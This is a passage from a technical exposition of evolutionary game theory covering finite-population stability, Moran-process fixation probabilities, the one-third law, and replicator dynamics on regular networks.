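### Simulations that moved away from the equilibrium

David Fogel, Gary Fogel and Peter Andrews argued in the 1990s that finite populations undermine the concept of an ESS much more thoroughly. In *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies*, Ficici and Pollack describe how the three designed their simulations and dispute their conclusion. The simulations used a Hawk-Dove game in which a Hawk gets −25 against a Hawk and 50 against a Dove, while a Dove gets 0 against a Hawk and 15 against a Dove. The infinite-population ESS therefore has 7/12 Hawks, or 58.3%.

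In the first simulations, from 1995, populations of 60, 600 and 6,000 started exactly at this share. Everyone played everyone else, and copies of the better-scoring half then replaced the other half. In one version the payoffs varied at random around their averages. When two Hawks met, for example, one received 50 and the other lost 100. The populations of 60 and 600 fluctuated erratically or went through short-lived cycles, and the population of 6,000 ended up all Hawk. With fixed payoffs, the population became all Hawk immediately.

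Ficici and Pollack attribute this result to the replacement rule. If 55% of the population are Hawks, Hawks earn more than Doves, so the better-scoring half contains only Hawks, and so does the next generation. This would happen in an infinite population too, so the result does not show that finite size destabilises an ESS. The rule is also not payoff-monotonic in the sense the folk theorem requires, because it does not depend on how the strategies' payoffs differ within the surviving half.

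In *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies*, Fogel, Fogel and Andrews (1997) extended the simulations to other conditions, including reproduction in proportion to payoff. The average share of Hawks still differed from 7/12 by a statistically significant amount. They concluded that an ESS may explain a finite population's behaviour poorly even under conditions close to those of the infinite model. Fogel, Andrews and Fogel then studied small populations and variable payoffs further in *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies in small populations*.

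Part of the discrepancy arises because Fogel and colleagues tested their results against the infinite-population share, which is 35 Hawks in a population of 60. When nobody plays themselves, the balance in this game is at 7N/12 + 2/3 Hawks, or 35.67 in a population of that size.

To find out whether anything else was involved, Ficici and Pollack let members play themselves as well, which puts the balance back at exactly 7/12. They simulated five population sizes, with 100 runs of 2,000 generations each. Each member of a new generation was the offspring of a randomly drawn parent, with chances proportional to payoff. The average share of Hawks was still too low:

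| Population size | Average share of Hawks | Shortfall in number of Hawks |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57.82% | 0.31 |
| 120 | 58.07% | 0.32 |
| 300 | 58.23% | 0.31 |
| 600 | 58.29% | 0.28 |
| 900 | 58.30% | 0.32 |

This happens because selection corrects an excess of Hawks more strongly than a shortage. If the share of Hawks is ten percentage points below the state with equal payoffs, selection raises it by 4.1 points in the next generation. If it is ten points above, selection lowers it by 4.9. Random draws keep moving the population in both directions, and it takes longer to return from below. As long as both strategies survive, the population settles into fluctuations in which the upward and downward effects of selection cancel on average, and the mean share of Hawks generally differs from the share at which payoffs are equal. For a population of 60, a calculation from the probabilities of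 moving between states predicted an average of 57.80%, almost exactly what the simulations produced.

Ficici and Pollack also tried a method of selecting parents that keeps each strategy's number of offspring within one of the expected value. The population then stayed as close to 7/12 as possible with a whole number of individuals.

Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, cite both groups for the observation that small populations might not reach an ESS. When reproduction is proportional to payoff, however, the deviations are small. Leaving out self-play raises the balance point by two thirds of a Hawk, and random sampling lowers the average by about a third of a Hawk, at every population size tested. Individual runs with 60 members fluctuate widely, but around a value that the infinite-population theory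 predicts quite well.

### When fitness depends on a few games

Another deviation from the theory does not shrink as the population grows. So far, each member's fitness has depended on its average payoff against everyone else. But an animal may fight only once or twice before it reproduces or dies, so its fitness depends on which opponents it happened to meet. Roca and colleagues model this by letting s randomly chosen pairs play between one reproduction and the next. One member, chosen with probability proportional to its accumulated payoff, then reproduces, and its offspring replaces a random member. All payoffs are reset to zero before the next round.

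If s is large, everyone's payoff is close to its expected value and the usual equilibria reappear. If s = 1, only the two members who have just played can reproduce. When both use the same strategy, that strategy gets the offspring however much or little they earned. When a user of A meets a user of B, A gets the offspring with probability b/(b + c). Working through the possible pairs and replacements, the expected change in the number of A users is

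[i(N − i)/(N(N − 1))] × (b − c)/(b + c).

Its sign depends only on whether b exceeds c, as in a population of two, but here this holds for every N. The payoffs that users of the same strategy get from each other have no effect because neither user is competing against a different strategy.

Roca and colleagues illustrate this with three games between cooperators (C) and defectors (D). Snowdrift is another name for Hawk-Dove, with cooperators as Doves.

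| Game | C against C | C against D | D against C | D against D | Outcome with many games | Outcome with one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.01 | C takes over | D takes over |
| Stag Hunt | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.2 | C takes over from above 49% C, otherwise D | D takes over |
| Snowdrift | 1 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.01 | both persist for a long time around 19% C | D takes over |

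With one game, defectors take over from almost any starting mix. In the Harmony game, this happens even though cooperation earns more than defection against either type of opponent. A defector who meets a cooperator earns three times as much as the cooperator, and no other encounter affects the direction of selection.

The number of games needed to restore the usual outcome depends on the payoffs. In the Harmony game, the change comes at two or three games per reproduction, whether the population has 10, 100 or 1,000 members, and with ten games the results match those of the replicator equation. The Stag Hunt takes about 100 games per reproduction. With fewer games, defectors win from a wider range of starting mixes.

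With so few games, most members have collected nothing and have no chance to reproduce. To test whether this explains the result, Roca and colleagues gave everyone a baseline fitness in addition to their payoffs, and they report that the pattern stayed qualitatively the same. It cannot stay the same for every baseline, however. If the baseline is large, total fitness hardly varies from one game to the next, so each member's chance of reproducing is nearly linear in its payoff and expected payoffs again decide the direction of selection. In a large population playing the Harmony game with s = 1, a combined baseline of 10 is enough to make the expected number of cooperators rise at every mix. The reversal thus requires both few games and strong selection.

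## Finite populations: chance, fixation and how long an equilibrium lasts

In a finite population, a strategy with the higher payoff can still die out by bad luck. The standard model of this is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran devised for genes with fixed effects on reproduction. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, applied it to games. Each step works as follows:

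1. Everyone plays everyone else. A member's fitness is 1 − w + w × (average payoff), where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection.
2. One member reproduces, and each member's chance of being that one is proportional to its fitness.
3. The offspring uses its parent's strategy and replaces a randomly chosen member, possibly the parent.

Suppose that i of the N members use strategy A and have fitness fᵢ, while the rest use B and have fitness gᵢ. The number of A users rises by one if an A user reproduces and a B user dies, and falls by one in the opposite case. The probabilities are

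- up: T⁺ = [ifᵢ/(ifᵢ + (N − i)gᵢ)] × (N − i)/N
- down: T⁻ = [(N − i)gᵢ/(ifᵢ + (N − i)gᵢ)] × i/N

If both strategies are present and all fitnesses are positive, both probabilities are positive, so no mixed population is a rest point. Fewer than N steps in the same direction turn any mixed population into a uniform one. Such a run has a positive probability, so it eventually happens. After that nothing changes, because every offspring uses the only remaining strategy.

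The rest points of the process are therefore exactly the uniform populations, whether or not they are Nash equilibria. A mixed equilibrium is not a rest point. In a population of six Hawks and four Doves, for example, both strategies earn the same, but the next step changes the number of Hawks with probability 0.48. Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, note that imitation also eventually makes the population uniform with probability 1, if nobody adopts an unused strategy and users of any strategy sometimes abandon it while other strategies are in use.

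### The chance that one mutant takes over

All uniform populations are rest points, so we need another way to tell the stable ones from the unstable ones. One is to introduce a single mutant and find the probability that its descendants take over, called the mutant's fixation probability, ρ.

Let φᵢ be the probability that A takes over from a state with i users. It equals the average of its values after the next step:

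φᵢ = T⁺φᵢ₊₁ + T⁻φᵢ₋₁ + (1 − T⁺ − T⁻)φᵢ.

Rearranging gives

φᵢ₊₁ − φᵢ = rᵢ(φᵢ − φᵢ₋₁), where rᵢ = T⁻/T⁺ = gᵢ/fᵢ.

Since φ₀ = 0, the first increment is φ₁ = ρ. The next ones are ρr₁, ρr₁r₂ and so on. There are N increments, and they add up to φ_N = 1, so

1/ρ = 1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₁r₂r₃ + … (N terms).

If the game has no effect on fitness, every ratio is 1 and ρ = 1/N, which is the neutral benchmark. Taylor and colleagues also give the formula for a mutant whose fitness is always r times that of the residents, ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/rᴺ). In a population of 20, a neutral mutant has a 5% chance of taking over, compared with 10.7% for a mutant that is 10% fitter and 1.5% for one that is 10% less fit. Under the replicator equation, the fitter of the two types would always take over.

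### Two conditions for stability

Nowak and colleagues call a strategy B evolutionarily stable in a population of size N, or an ESS_N, if it meets two conditions against every alternative A:

- A single A mutant has lower fitness than the residents (the invasion condition).
- The fixation probability of A is below 1/N (the replacement condition).

The second condition is necessary because a mutant that does badly at first may do well once chance has made it more common. Under weak selection, it reduces to a simple inequality. Let hᵢ be A's payoff advantage when it has i users. For small w, each ratio rᵢ is about 1 − whᵢ. It appears in N − i of the terms in the formula for 1/ρ, so

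1/ρ ≈ N − w[(N − 1)h₁ + (N − 2)h₂ + …].

Selection therefore favours replacement if the sum in brackets is positive. As before, for the payoff rows (a, b) and (c, d),

(N − 1)hᵢ = i(a − c) + (N − i)(b − d) − (a − d).

Adding these up with their weights gives

ρ ≈ (1/N)(1 + wD/6), where D = a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) − c(N + 1) − d(2N − 4).

So A replaces B more often than a neutral mutant would if

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4).

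In a Stag Hunt where a share in a stag is worth 5 and a hare is worth 1, the payoffs are a = 5, b = 0 and c = d = 1, with stag hunting as A. Everyone hunting hares is a strict Nash equilibrium, so hare hunting is an ESS. It also resists invasion in a population of 20, because a lone stag hunter earns 0 while everyone else earns 1. But the two sides of the replacement inequality are 90 and 57, so under weak selection stag hunters replace hare hunters more often than a neutral mutant would, and hare hunting is not an ESS_N.

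Stag hunters earn less than hare hunters as long as there are at most four of them, and more from five on. A single mutant's descendants must first reach five by luck. When selection is weak, it hardly hinders them on the way, and the advantage they gain later is much larger. When selection is stronger, few of them get that far. The exact formula gives the following results for N = 20:

| Strength of selection w | Fixation probability of a stag hunter |
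|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 0.01 | 5.3% |
| 0.1 | 6.4% |
| 0.3 | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 0 |

At w = 1, a lone stag hunter has no fitness and cannot reproduce.

The table also shows that payoff invariance fails in the Moran process. Only ratios of fitness matter, so adding 9 to every payoff at w = 1 has the same effect as reducing w to 0.1. The addition raises the stag hunter's chance from zero to 6.4% but leaves the replicator equation unchanged.

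In some games, both conditions are easy to meet. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (Das Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) compares two ways of making decisions, one more rational than the other. When a less rational resident meets a more rational mutant, both earn the same, but each earns less than a resident does against another resident. Residents also earn more against each other than mutants do. These payoffs satisfy both conditions in every population of more than two.

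### The one-third law

As N grows, the replacement inequality approaches

a + 2b > c + 2d.

This means that A earns more than B when one third of the population uses A. The fraction comes from the weights N − i. A's advantage at a share x of A users has a weight proportional to 1 − x, so small shares count more, and the average share under these weights is 1/3. Since A's advantage is linear in x, its weighted average equals its value at x = 1/3.

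If A and B are both strict equilibria, A earns more than B only when the share of A users exceeds x*, the unstable equilibrium between them. If x* < 1/3, an A mutant in a large population under weak selection is more likely to replace B than a neutral mutant is. Nowak and colleagues call this the 1/3 law. The Stag Hunt above meets this condition, with x* = 1/5. The law also applies to B, whose share at the unstable equilibrium is 1 − x*, so selection favors B replacing A if x* > 2/3. Both strict equilibria are therefore stable against such replacement if x* is between 1/3 and 2/3, and only one is if x* is outside that range.

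The earlier Stag Hunt, in which a share in a stag is worth 3 and a hare 2, is a borderline case because the hare hunters' share at the unstable equilibrium is exactly 1/3, so the exact inequality is needed. For a single hare hunter among stag hunters, D = 6 at every population size, which gives a fixation probability of about (1 + w)/N. Stag hunting therefore never meets the replacement condition under weak selection, although it resists invasion in populations of five or more.

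Nowak and colleagues developed the law to explain how cooperation could start. They considered a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1 that lasts for n rounds. Players either always defect or play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3n each, and two defectors earn n each. When the two strategies meet, tit-for-tat earns n − 1 and the defector earns n + 4. Always defecting is a strict equilibrium, but the share of tit-for-tat players at the unstable equilibrium is only 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/17 for ten rounds. In large populations, weak selection favours tit-for-tat replacing defectors if the game lasts more than 3 rounds. With N = 4 the game must last more than 6.75 rounds, and with N = 3 more than 10.5.

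A single cooperator can be enough to start replacement, whereas earlier explanations had assumed that a group had to appear at once. But the mutant is favoured only relative to a neutral one, whose chance of taking over is 1/N. Even a favoured mutant usually dies out, and in a large population its chance of taking over can be tiny.

### Weak selection or a large population first

The one-third law requires selection so weak that Nw is small. Nowak and colleagues point out that if w stays fixed while N grows, the fixation probability of any given mutant against a strict equilibrium tends to zero. In the Stag Hunt with w = 0.1, a single stag hunter in a population of 20 is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant. In a population of 200, its fixation probability is about 0.25%, half the neutral value, because stag hunters must reach 41 by chance before they earn more than hare hunters.

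Taylor and colleagues found the same pattern at full selection strength, with a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2. Here x* = 2/9, and selection favours A replacing B only in populations of 10 to 76. In smaller populations, A helps its competitors too much for selection to favour it, and in larger ones selection against rare A users is too effective. *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability* describes the general problem that different limits lead to different concepts of stability, which can give conflicting predictions for large but finite populations.

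The order in which we choose the payoffs and the population size also matters. For any population size N, some payoffs make a strict equilibrium very vulnerable. Suppose A users earn an enormous amount from each other, and B users earn nothing from A users. Once there are two A users, they almost certainly take over. A single A mutant among B users therefore only has to reproduce before it dies, which happens about half the time under weak selection.

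Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, show that such cases can persist even if mutants differ only slightly from residents. In games where groups share the benefit of their members' contributions, payoffs can be chosen for each population size N so that selection opposes the invasion of arbitrarily similar mutants but favours their fixation. For some games, the outcome also depends on the rule that turns fitness into reproduction, however large the population. Traulsen and colleagues report the same weak-selection inequality for the Moran process and an imitation rule, but one cannot assume such agreement in general.

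### Following the replicator equation for a while

Over a limited time, a large population does follow its deterministic equation. Benaïm and Weibull consider processes in which one member at a time may switch strategy, with probabilities that depend continuously on the population state. Let one unit of time contain N such opportunities. For a game with n strategies and a fixed time span, they prove that in large enough populations

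Pr(largest deviation ≥ ε) ≤ 2(n − 1) exp(−cε²N).

The deviation is the gap between a strategy's actual share and the share the equation predicts, and the largest deviation is the maximum over all strategies and the whole time span. The constant c is positive and doesn't depend on N or ε. Doubling the population squares the exponential factor. Halving the margin ε without weakening the bound requires a population four times as large.

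Traulsen and colleagues derive an equation for the deviations themselves. Let x = i/N. Each step moves x up by 1/N with probability T⁺ and down by 1/N with probability T⁻. Over the N steps in one unit of time, these moves add up to an average change of T⁺ − T⁻ and a variance of about (T⁺ + T⁻)/N. For large N, the process therefore approximately follows

dx/dt = (T⁺ − T⁻) + √((T⁺ + T⁻)/N) ξ,

where ξ is random noise with mean zero and no correlation over time.

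In their imitation rule, a random member compares its payoff with another member's and copies that member's strategy with probability 1/2 + (w/2) × (payoff difference)/(largest possible difference). Then T⁺ − T⁻ is the right-hand side of the replicator equation times a constant, and T⁺ + T⁻ = x(1 − x). When half the population uses each strategy, the factor in front of ξ is 0.05 for N = 100 and 0.005 for N = 10,000. The factor is zero when one strategy is missing, so uniform populations remain rest points. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* extends the derivation to more strategies and to mutation.

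The Moran process leads to a version of the replicator equation in which the rate of change is divided by average fitness. In a single population this affects only the speed. With two interacting populations it can change the outcome, because their speeds change by different factors. Traulsen and colleagues show this for a game that Richard Dawkins called the Battle of the Sexes, in which females are coy or fast and males are faithful or philandering. Each strategy does well until the other sex adapts to it. The replicator equation has closed orbits around the mixed equilibrium, while the equation for the Moran process has paths that spiral into it. In simulations of the Moran process, populations above a critical size move inwards on average, but smaller ones spiral outwards until a strategy is lost. Under the imitation rule, populations of every finite size drift outwards.

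### How long a mixed equilibrium lasts

A mixed ESS cannot last forever in the Moran process, but it can last a very long time. Benaïm and Weibull prove that if the deterministic path enters the basin of an attractor, a large population very probably gets close to the attractor and stays near it for a time that grows at least exponentially with N.

A game that Claussen (2008), in *Discrete stochastic processes, replicator and Fokker-Planck equations of coevolutionary dynamics*, uses as an example allows an exact calculation. Players earn 1 if they choose different strategies and 0 if they choose the same one, so the mixed equilibrium is at one half. Let w = 1. With i users of A, each A user has fitness (N − i)/(N − 1) and each B user i/(N − 1). The two groups therefore have the same total fitness, and the parent is equally likely to come from either. The probabilities are

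T⁺ = (N − i)/(2N) and T⁻ = i/(2N).

The more common strategy is more likely to lose a member, which pulls the population back towards an even split.

To find the average lifetime, suppose for a moment that these formulas also held for uniform populations, so that a lost strategy could return. In the long run, the fraction of time with i users of A would then equal the probability of i heads in N tosses of a fair coin. The population would be uniform for a fraction 2/2ᴺ of the time, so two successive uniform steps would be 2ᴺ⁻¹ steps apart on average. After a uniform step, the next one is uniform too with probability 1/2. Otherwise one member has the other strategy, and the average time until the population is uniform again is some number H. So

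1 + H/2 = 2ᴺ⁻¹, which gives H = 2ᴺ − 2.

The return of lost strategies does not affect H, because H covers only the time before the population becomes uniform. A population that starts with a single mutant therefore takes 2ᴺ − 2 steps on average to become uniform, which is 1,022 steps for ten members and about a million for twenty. A hundred members would take about 10³⁰ steps, or roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe at a billion steps per second. The average is slightly longer if the population starts evenly split.

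Weaker selection shortens these lifetimes considerably. With w = 0, the population drifts to uniformity in a number of steps that grows only as N².

### Why the order of the limits matters

Now suppose that A's payoff advantage is 0.52 − x, so that the replicator equation leads every mixed population to 52% A. To keep the calculation simple, let fitness be exp(w × payoff) with w = 0.1. The ratio rᵢ is then exp(−w(0.52 − i/N)), and the product of the first k ratios is approximately

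exp(NwV(k/N)), where V(x) = x²/2 − 0.52x.

The function V, which Chalub and Souza (2026) call the fitness potential in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, is minus the accumulated payoff advantage of A. The population tends to move towards lower values of V, and V is lowest at the mixed equilibrium. To lose a strategy, the population must move to higher values of V until it reaches one of the two ends, where everyone plays the same strategy.

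The probability that A takes over from i users is the sum of the first i terms in the formula for 1/ρ, divided by the sum of all N terms. For large N, nearly the whole sum comes from terms near the two ends, because V is lower in between. The probability is therefore nearly the same from any starting state that is not close to an end. But V(0) = 0 and V(1) = −0.02, so relative to the first terms, the last ones shrink by a factor of about e⁻² for every additional 1,000 members. From the equilibrium, the results are:

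| Population size | Probability that A takes over |
|---|---|
| 500 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 87% |
| 2,000 | 98% |
| 5,000 | more than 99.99% |

As the population grows, it becomes more certain that everyone ends up using A, but this takes longer. The climb from the equilibrium to the state where everyone uses A has a height of about 0.115, so the equilibrium's lifetime grows roughly as exp(0.0115N), or by a factor of about 100,000 for every additional 1,000 members.

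The two limits thus give different answers:

- If we fix the time and let N go to infinity, a population that starts at 52% A stays there.
- If we fix N and let time go to infinity, the population becomes uniform. If we then let N go to infinity, the probability that it is all A tends to 1.

Universal A is not a Nash equilibrium, since a B mutant would earn more. The random process always settles, but never at a Nash equilibrium in this game, so claim (c) has no counterpart here. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (Knight, Palmer-Liyu and Hutton, 2026) describes the ESS and fixation probability as asymptotically consistent because the Moran process converges to the replicator equation. That convergence holds over fixed times, whereas fixation probabilities describe what happens after unlimited time.

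Chalub and Souza work out when the two kinds of model agree. They let selection weaken as the population grows, but slowly enough that Nw still goes to infinity. They call the models compatible if starting states with the same limit under the replicator equation also have the same limiting fixation probability, which must be strictly between 0 and 1 when that limit is mixed. The models are compatible if one strategy always earns more, or if both strategies are strict equilibria. In the second case, a population that starts exactly at the unstable equilibrium ends at each uniform state with probability 1/2, whereas under the replicator equation it stays there.

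When two strategies coexist in a two-player game, the models are compatible only if the mixed equilibrium is at exactly 1/2. Otherwise one end of the landscape is lower than the other, and in large populations the strategy that is more common at the equilibrium almost always takes over. Games with more players can have other potentials, and with three players both ends can be equally high for any equilibrium between 1/3 and 2/3. The closer the equilibrium is to 0 or 1, the more players this takes.

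An arbitrarily small change in payoffs can destroy this balance, and Chalub and Souza found that even rounding errors can do so. In a symmetric four-player game, A should take over an evenly split population with probability exactly 1/2. When they computed the exact formula in the obvious way, the computed probability approached zero as N grew.

Compatibility describes where a population ends up and is a poor guide to how long it takes to get there. Chalub and Souza suggest that very long persistence may be limited to compatible equilibria, and they show that in populations of 100, mixed equilibria close to 1/2 last longest. But the lifetime of the equilibrium at 52%, which is not compatible, also grows exponentially. If selection weakens in the way they assume, the exponent grows more slowly than N but still without limit.

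This also bears on the explanation Chalub and Souza propose for Lewontin's paradox, the observation that large populations have much less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts. They argue that selection may contribute to the low diversity, since most mixed equilibria disappear in the large-population limit of their model. This can explain the paradox only if real populations have had enough time to lose a strategy, and in the model that time grows very quickly with population size.

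## Networks with equal numbers of neighbours: the same theorem for a different game

Many animals and people interact with a few neighbours rather than random members of the whole population. In a network model, each individual occupies a node and plays only against the individuals it is linked to. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, showed that if the population is infinite, everyone has k neighbours and selection is weak, the strategy shares still follow a replicator equation, but its payoffs differ from those of the game the individuals play.

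Each individual plays all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. If the total is P, its fitness is 1 − w + wP, where w is again the strength of selection. In a structured population it also matters how individuals replace each other. Ohtsuki and Nowak compare three update rules:

- Birth-death: one member reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.
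- Death-birth: a random member dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place with chances proportional to their fitness.
- Imitation: a random member reconsiders its strategy and either keeps it or copies a neighbour's, with chances proportional to fitness.

A fourth rule, in which a random member compares payoffs with one random neighbour, leads to the same equation as birth-death updating.

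### Neighbours become alike

Offspring settle next to their parents, so neighbours use the same strategy more often than they would by chance. To find out how much more often, we first ignore selection (w = 0). Let x be the share of the population that uses strategy A, and let m be the share of links that join an A user to a B user. If individuals were placed at random, m would be 2x(1 − x).

Suppose that a random member dies and the offspring of a random neighbour takes its place. The dead member had km mixed links on average. The newcomer has none with its parent, since both use the same strategy. Its other k − 1 links lead to the dead member's other neighbours, and each of these links is mixed if that neighbour's strategy differs from the parent's. If m₂ is the probability that two neighbours of the same member differ, the number of mixed links stays constant on average when

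km = (k − 1)m₂.

This equation isn't enough, because m₂ depends on individuals two steps apart, whose similarity depends on individuals further apart still. Pair approximation cuts this chain short. It assumes that once we know an individual's strategy, the strategies of its neighbours are independent of each other. A share m/(2x) of an A user's neighbours use B, and a share m/(2(1 − x)) of a B user's neighbours use A. Averaging over both kinds of individual gives

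m₂ = m(2 − m/(2x(1 − x))).

Substituting this into the balance equation gives

m = 2x(1 − x)(k − 2)/(k − 1).

The network therefore has only (k − 2)/(k − 1) as many mixed links as a random arrangement. The share of A users among an A user's neighbours is x + (1 − x)/(k − 1), while among a B user's neighbours it is x(k − 2)/(k − 1). For k = 4 and x = 10%, these shares are 40% and 6.7%. They always differ by 1/(k − 1), whatever x is. (The method requires k > 2, since for k = 2 it would leave no mixed links at all.)

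Without selection, x does not change on average, so weak selection changes it at a rate proportional to w. The links rearrange at a rate that does not depend on w. If w is small, they reach their balance before x has moved noticeably, so we can calculate the slow change in x as if m always had the value above. The neighbourhoods then depend only on the overall shares, and so do the expected changes in those shares.

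### The altered payoffs

For n strategies, the result is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(((A + B)x)ᵢ − x·Ax),

up to a constant that sets the speed. A is the payoff matrix of the game, and the entries bᵢⱼ of B depend on the update rule:

| Update rule | Added term bᵢⱼ |
|---|---|
| Birth-death | (aᵢᵢ + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ − aⱼⱼ)/(k − 2) |
| Death-birth | ((k + 1)aᵢᵢ + aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ − (k + 1)aⱼⱼ)/((k + 1)(k − 2)) |
| Imitation | ((k + 3)aᵢᵢ + 3aᵢⱼ − 3aⱼᵢ − (k + 3)aⱼⱼ)/((k + 3)(k − 2)) |

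Each term contains two payoff differences. The first, aᵢᵢ − aⱼⱼ, matters because users of the same strategy cluster together, so a strategy benefits from a high payoff against itself. The second, aᵢⱼ − aⱼᵢ, matters because neighbours also compete for places, so it helps to earn more than a neighbour in a direct encounter. The two differences have equal weight under birth-death updating, but under death-birth updating the first counts k + 1 times as much as the second.

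In this local competition, one strategy gains what the other loses, so bⱼᵢ = −bᵢⱼ. The added terms cancel in the population average, which is still x·Ax. As k grows, these terms shrink towards zero and the equation approaches the ordinary replicator equation. In a zero-sum game, bᵢⱼ is a fixed multiple of aᵢⱼ, so the network changes only the speed of the dynamics. For example, in rock-paper-scissors with equal wins and losses, the shares still follow closed orbits.

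Since the equation is a replicator equation, the folk theorem applies without a new proof, but it now concerns the Nash equilibria of A + B. The individuals' best replies still depend on A alone, because someone who switches strategy gets the payoffs in A from each neighbour. The population can therefore leave a strict equilibrium of A and settle at a state that is not an equilibrium of A.

### When cooperation spreads

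The donation game is a simple Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, and a defector does nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 4 against a cooperator and −1 against a defector, while a defector earns 5 and 0 respectively. Universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict.

On a network with k = 4 and death-birth updating, the added term for a cooperator against a defector is

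(5 × 4 − 1 − 5 − 5 × 0)/(5 × 2) = 1.4.

It raises the cooperator's payoff against a defector from −1 to 0.4 and lowers the defector's payoff against a cooperator from 5 to 3.6. The altered game has very different incentives:

| Altered payoff to | against Cooperate | against Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4 | 0.4 |
| Defect | 3.6 | 0 |

Cooperation now earns 0.4 more against either opponent, so the share x of cooperators follows

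dx/dt = 0.4x(1 − x).

Cooperators take over from any starting share above zero. Universal defection is still a rest point, but it is unstable because its transversal eigenvalue, 0.4, is positive. Yet a single defector in the all-cooperator population would earn 20 from its four neighbours, compared with 16 if it cooperated.

For general values, the altered advantage of cooperation is

- birth-death: −kc/(k − 2)
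- death-birth: k(b − kc)/((k + 1)(k − 2))
- imitation: k(b − (k + 2)c)/((k + 3)(k − 2))

Cooperation thus spreads under death-birth updating if b/c > k, under imitation if b/c > k + 2, and never under birth-death updating. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues had already derived the first two conditions in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (2006) by comparing fixation probabilities.

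Counting cooperators shows where the rule comes from. Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the place of a neighbour who has just died. Both received the same payoff from that neighbour, so only their other k − 1 neighbours matter. The share of cooperators among these is higher by 1/(k − 1) for the cooperator, so it has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. It gains an additional b and loses kc, so it does better than the defector if b > kc.

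Under birth-death updating, the cooperator and the defector compete for each other's place, so they are neighbours. Among its other k − 1 neighbours, the cooperator again has on average one more cooperator than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator next to it. Both therefore receive help from the same number of cooperators on average, so the benefit cancels however large it is, and only the cooperator gives up payoff to help.

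If each step follows the death-birth rule with probability δ and the birth-death rule otherwise, the condition becomes b/c > k/δ. In *Mixed updating in structured populations*, Brewster, Huang and colleagues (2025) credit this result to earlier work. If k = 4 and the two rules are equally likely, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost.

The same comparison shows what happens to payoff invariance. A constant added to every payoff still cancels out, because everyone has the same number of neighbours. In an infinite well-mixed population, so does a separate constant for each column. The benefit b is such a constant, since everyone who meets a cooperator receives it, and this is why it has no effect there. It has none under birth-death updating either. But under death-birth updating, if everyone who meets a user of strategy j receives an extra cⱼ, the added term changes by

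k(cᵢ − cⱼ)/((k + 1)(k − 2)).

Selection then favours strategies that benefit their users' neighbours. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, and suppose that a donor pays 5 to anyone who meets a cooperator. With death-birth updating and k = 4, the altered payoffs become 8 and 2.5 for cooperators and 7.5 and 1 for defectors, so cooperators take over, whereas defectors would have won without the donor.

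### Other games on the same network

With two strategies, the network has a simple effect. It adds the same number, bᵢⱼ, to the first strategy's payoff advantage at every mix. In Hawk-Dove and the Stag Hunt, this moves the mixed rest point. The results for k = 4, with the payoffs used earlier, are:

| Setting | Share of Hawks at the stable rest point | Share of stag hunters at the unstable rest point |
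|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | 50% | 67% |
| Birth-death | 50% | 83% |
| Imitation | 21% | 64% |
| Death-birth | 10% | 57% |

In both games, death-birth updating helps the strategy that does well against itself. With k = 3 it eliminates Hawks, even though a Hawk among Doves earns twice as much per encounter as the Doves do. Birth-death updating makes stag hunting harder to establish, because a hare hunter earns more than a stag hunter when the two meet.

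Birth-death updating leaves the Hawks at 50% here only because the cost of a fight is exactly twice the prize. It helps Hawks if the cost is lower and Doves if it is higher. This may explain a puzzling result from simulations by Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli, which showed that spatial structure can reduce cooperation in the Snowdrift game. One of their rules was similar to birth-death updating. Ohtsuki and Nowak find qualitative agreement with the simulations but note that they did not use weak selection.

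A network can also turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a different type of game. With death-birth updating and k = 3, Ohtsuki and Nowak give these two examples:

| Game | Altered payoffs to cooperators | Altered payoffs to defectors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators earn 5 and 0, defectors 8 and 1 | 5 and 2 | 6 and 1 | stable mix with half of each |
| Cooperators earn 15 and 0, defectors 16 and 8 | 15 and 3 | 13 and 8 | cooperators win from above 5/7, otherwise defectors |

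The first altered game has the structure of Hawk-Dove and the second that of a Stag Hunt.

With three strategies, the network can determine whether a population converges to a rest point. Ohtsuki and Nowak consider a version of rock-paper-scissors with the payoff rows (0, 1, 4), (1, 4, 0) and (−1, 6, 2). The interior rest point attracts if Zeeman's determinant, calculated after subtracting each column's diagonal entry, is positive. It is −2 in the well-mixed game, so the shares spiral outwards. With k = 3, it is −18 under birth-death updating, 6 under imitation and 6.75 under death-birth updating. Under the last two rules, the shares therefore converge from every starting point with all strategies present.

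### Evolutionary stability on a network

In *Evolutionary stability on graphs*, Ohtsuki and Nowak (2008) apply the altered payoffs to invasions by rare mutants. Let A users earn a against A and b against B, and let B users earn c and d. Leaving aside ties, A is an ESS on the network if it is a strict equilibrium of the altered game. This gives the following conditions:

- birth-death: (k − 1)a + b > (k − 1)c + d
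- death-birth: (k² − 1)a + b > (k² − k − 1)c + (k + 1)d
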